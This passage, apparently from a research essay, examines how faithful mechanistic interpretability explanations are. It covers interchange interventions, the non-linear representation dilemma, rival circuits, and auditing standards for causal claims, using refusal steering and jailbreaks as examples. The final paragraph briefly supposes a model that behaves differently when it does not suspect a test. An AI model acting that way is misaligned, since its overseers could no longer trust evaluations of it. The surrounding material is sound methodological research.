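A researcher who reads too much into a failed test can still give an unfaithful account of the network. If the network holds a redundant copy of a variable, swapping the matched activations may change nothing, so the hypothesis fails even though the network computes the variable. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network doesn't use the variable.

An intermediate IIA is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to evaluate formulas of the form (P AND Q) OR R, and found activations in layer 7 that matched the final answer with an IIA of about 0.78. They then grouped the inputs by which pairs could exchange these activations successfully. "P AND Q" was always false in one group and always true in the other. Exchanges usually worked within a group but not between groups, which suggested that the hypothesis needed a separate variable for "P AND Q".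 They added this variable and repeated the procedure, which recovered the rest of the formula.

### More than one explanation can fit

More than one hypothesis may pass every test. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak conditions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they are free to use arbitrarily complicated functions to relate the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on the indirect object identification (IOI) task with randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task.

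Requiring a linear function, as DAS does, avoids this problem but assumes that networks store information linearly. There is evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a function to allow. In their experiments, the function needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, which suggests a check. If a function of a given complexity works on a trained network but no function that simple works on an untrained one, the match is better evidence that training produced the algorithm.

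*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found multiple explanations for a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many of its circuits reproduced the output perfectly, and individual circuits had several consistent interpretations. The paper also tested two candidate algorithms, and each achieved a perfect IIA in more than one part of the network. Nobody can search a large language model this thoroughly, so it is unclear how many rival explanations a typical published circuit has.

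One response is to accept several explanations, provided each predicts the behaviour or helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues discuss this option alongside stricter criteria and a requirement that explanations pass several kinds of test. Wu and colleagues also accept that a network can have more than one valid description. In their view, the three-unit network copies its input in two ways.

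In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an explanation without identifying it. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate equivalence, they alter parts of each network that seem irrelevant to the task, which should give new implementations of the same algorithm, and compare the internal representations. They tested the method on networks that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. On a scale from 0 to 1, four sorting algorithms had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another and only 0.01 to two counting algorithms.

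This method still depends on the arrows missing from the causal graph. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Sun and Toneva altered components that earlier researchers had left out of their circuits. Those components could include a backup that stays inactive until another component is damaged, and altering it might change how the network responds to damage.

### Proposals for more careful claims

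Lin and Liu want all researchers who make a causal claim in a paper to say so in the abstract and name the strategy that supports it. The researchers should also list their assumptions in a numbered section, explain what would count against each one, and discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For the IOI circuit, the assumptions would be that the circuit includes every route the model uses for the task, that patching doesn't activate unused routes, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour.

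Lin and Liu audited ten papers to show the need for this. None had a section on these assumptions, and four didn't state them at all. Eight relied at least partly on a score, such as circuit fidelity, without explaining why it supported the causal claim. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so these figures can't show how common the problem is across the field.

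A second audit, in which two coders reviewed 30 papers, also found no dedicated sections, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, where no such section could appear. They agreed on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases.

Lin and Liu also consider the objection that interpretability may be closer to engineering than to causal science. If so, researchers can avoid the requirement by making no causal claims. Another objection is that lists of assumptions could become boilerplate, so reviewers would have to check that the lists include results that could prove the assumptions wrong.

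Joshi and colleagues propose matching each claim to one of three levels of evidence, and use refusal as an example:

- **Association.** If activations predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it.
- **Intervention.** If changing the activations changes refusals, the researcher can say that intervening there works under the tested conditions. It may not work on new jailbreaks, and it may not be *the* refusal mechanism.
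- **Counterfactual.** If a change would have made the model refuse one particular jailbreak, this supports a claim about that prompt but not about others.

These levels would discourage many exaggerated claims, but they don't distinguish finding an effect from finding none. Both results come from interventions, but only the second needs faithfulness to support a causal conclusion. The auditor could correctly label the experiment as interventional and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

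Researchers often report a single average from a limited number of tests, sometimes after checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good. Asiaee addresses this statistical weakness with certified interventional fidelity, which requires researchers to state which inputs and interventions the average covers. It also provides a confidence interval that stays valid no matter how often they check the results.

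The result of a faithfulness test can depend on the choice of interventions. Asiaee cut a layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256, then measured how often the two versions agreed after some units received their values from another image. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best method gave 99% agreement, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, the same method gave only 69% agreement.

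On the IOI task, restoring just three heads in a corrupted run recovered 96.4% of the normal behaviour, and restoring 13 recovered 97.2%. Both circuits passed a 90% threshold after little more than 100 tests, so a certified score is poor evidence that a circuit is complete. Asiaee acknowledges that the method makes estimates more reliable but can't establish that an explanation captures the causal structure. In the auditor's case, the method could certify that zeroing the feature rarely changes a refusal, but the auditor's mistake was in what they inferred from that result.

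### Useful predictions without a true graph

Some researchers take the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it makes useful predictions or gives people control over a model. Joshi and colleagues mention two successes that support this view. Concepts found by interpreting a model have helped chess grandmasters play better, and steering vectors can make language models refuse requests. Neither application needs a complete causal graph. Grant and colleagues likewise expect that large enough sets of test interventions will suffice for many practical projects.

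Failures of faithfulness do little to undermine predictions that people have already checked. It is harder to know when those successes will carry over to new conditions. Joshi and colleagues cite a case where a probe predicted a behaviour accurately but steering along the same direction didn't reliably change it, and another where a circuit broke down on different kinds of input.

An incomplete graph can fail in the same way. For example, a chain that omits a direct arrow can correctly predict which variables respond to each single intervention but still mispredict the effects of joint interventions.

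The pragmatic view is therefore most convincing when people use a model under conditions close to those they tested. But the auditor wants to know what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test, which is hard to reproduce in a test. A pragmatic auditor could drop the claim that the model doesn't use the feature, predict how often the model will refuse harmful requests in ordinary use, and check that prediction against records of real conversations.
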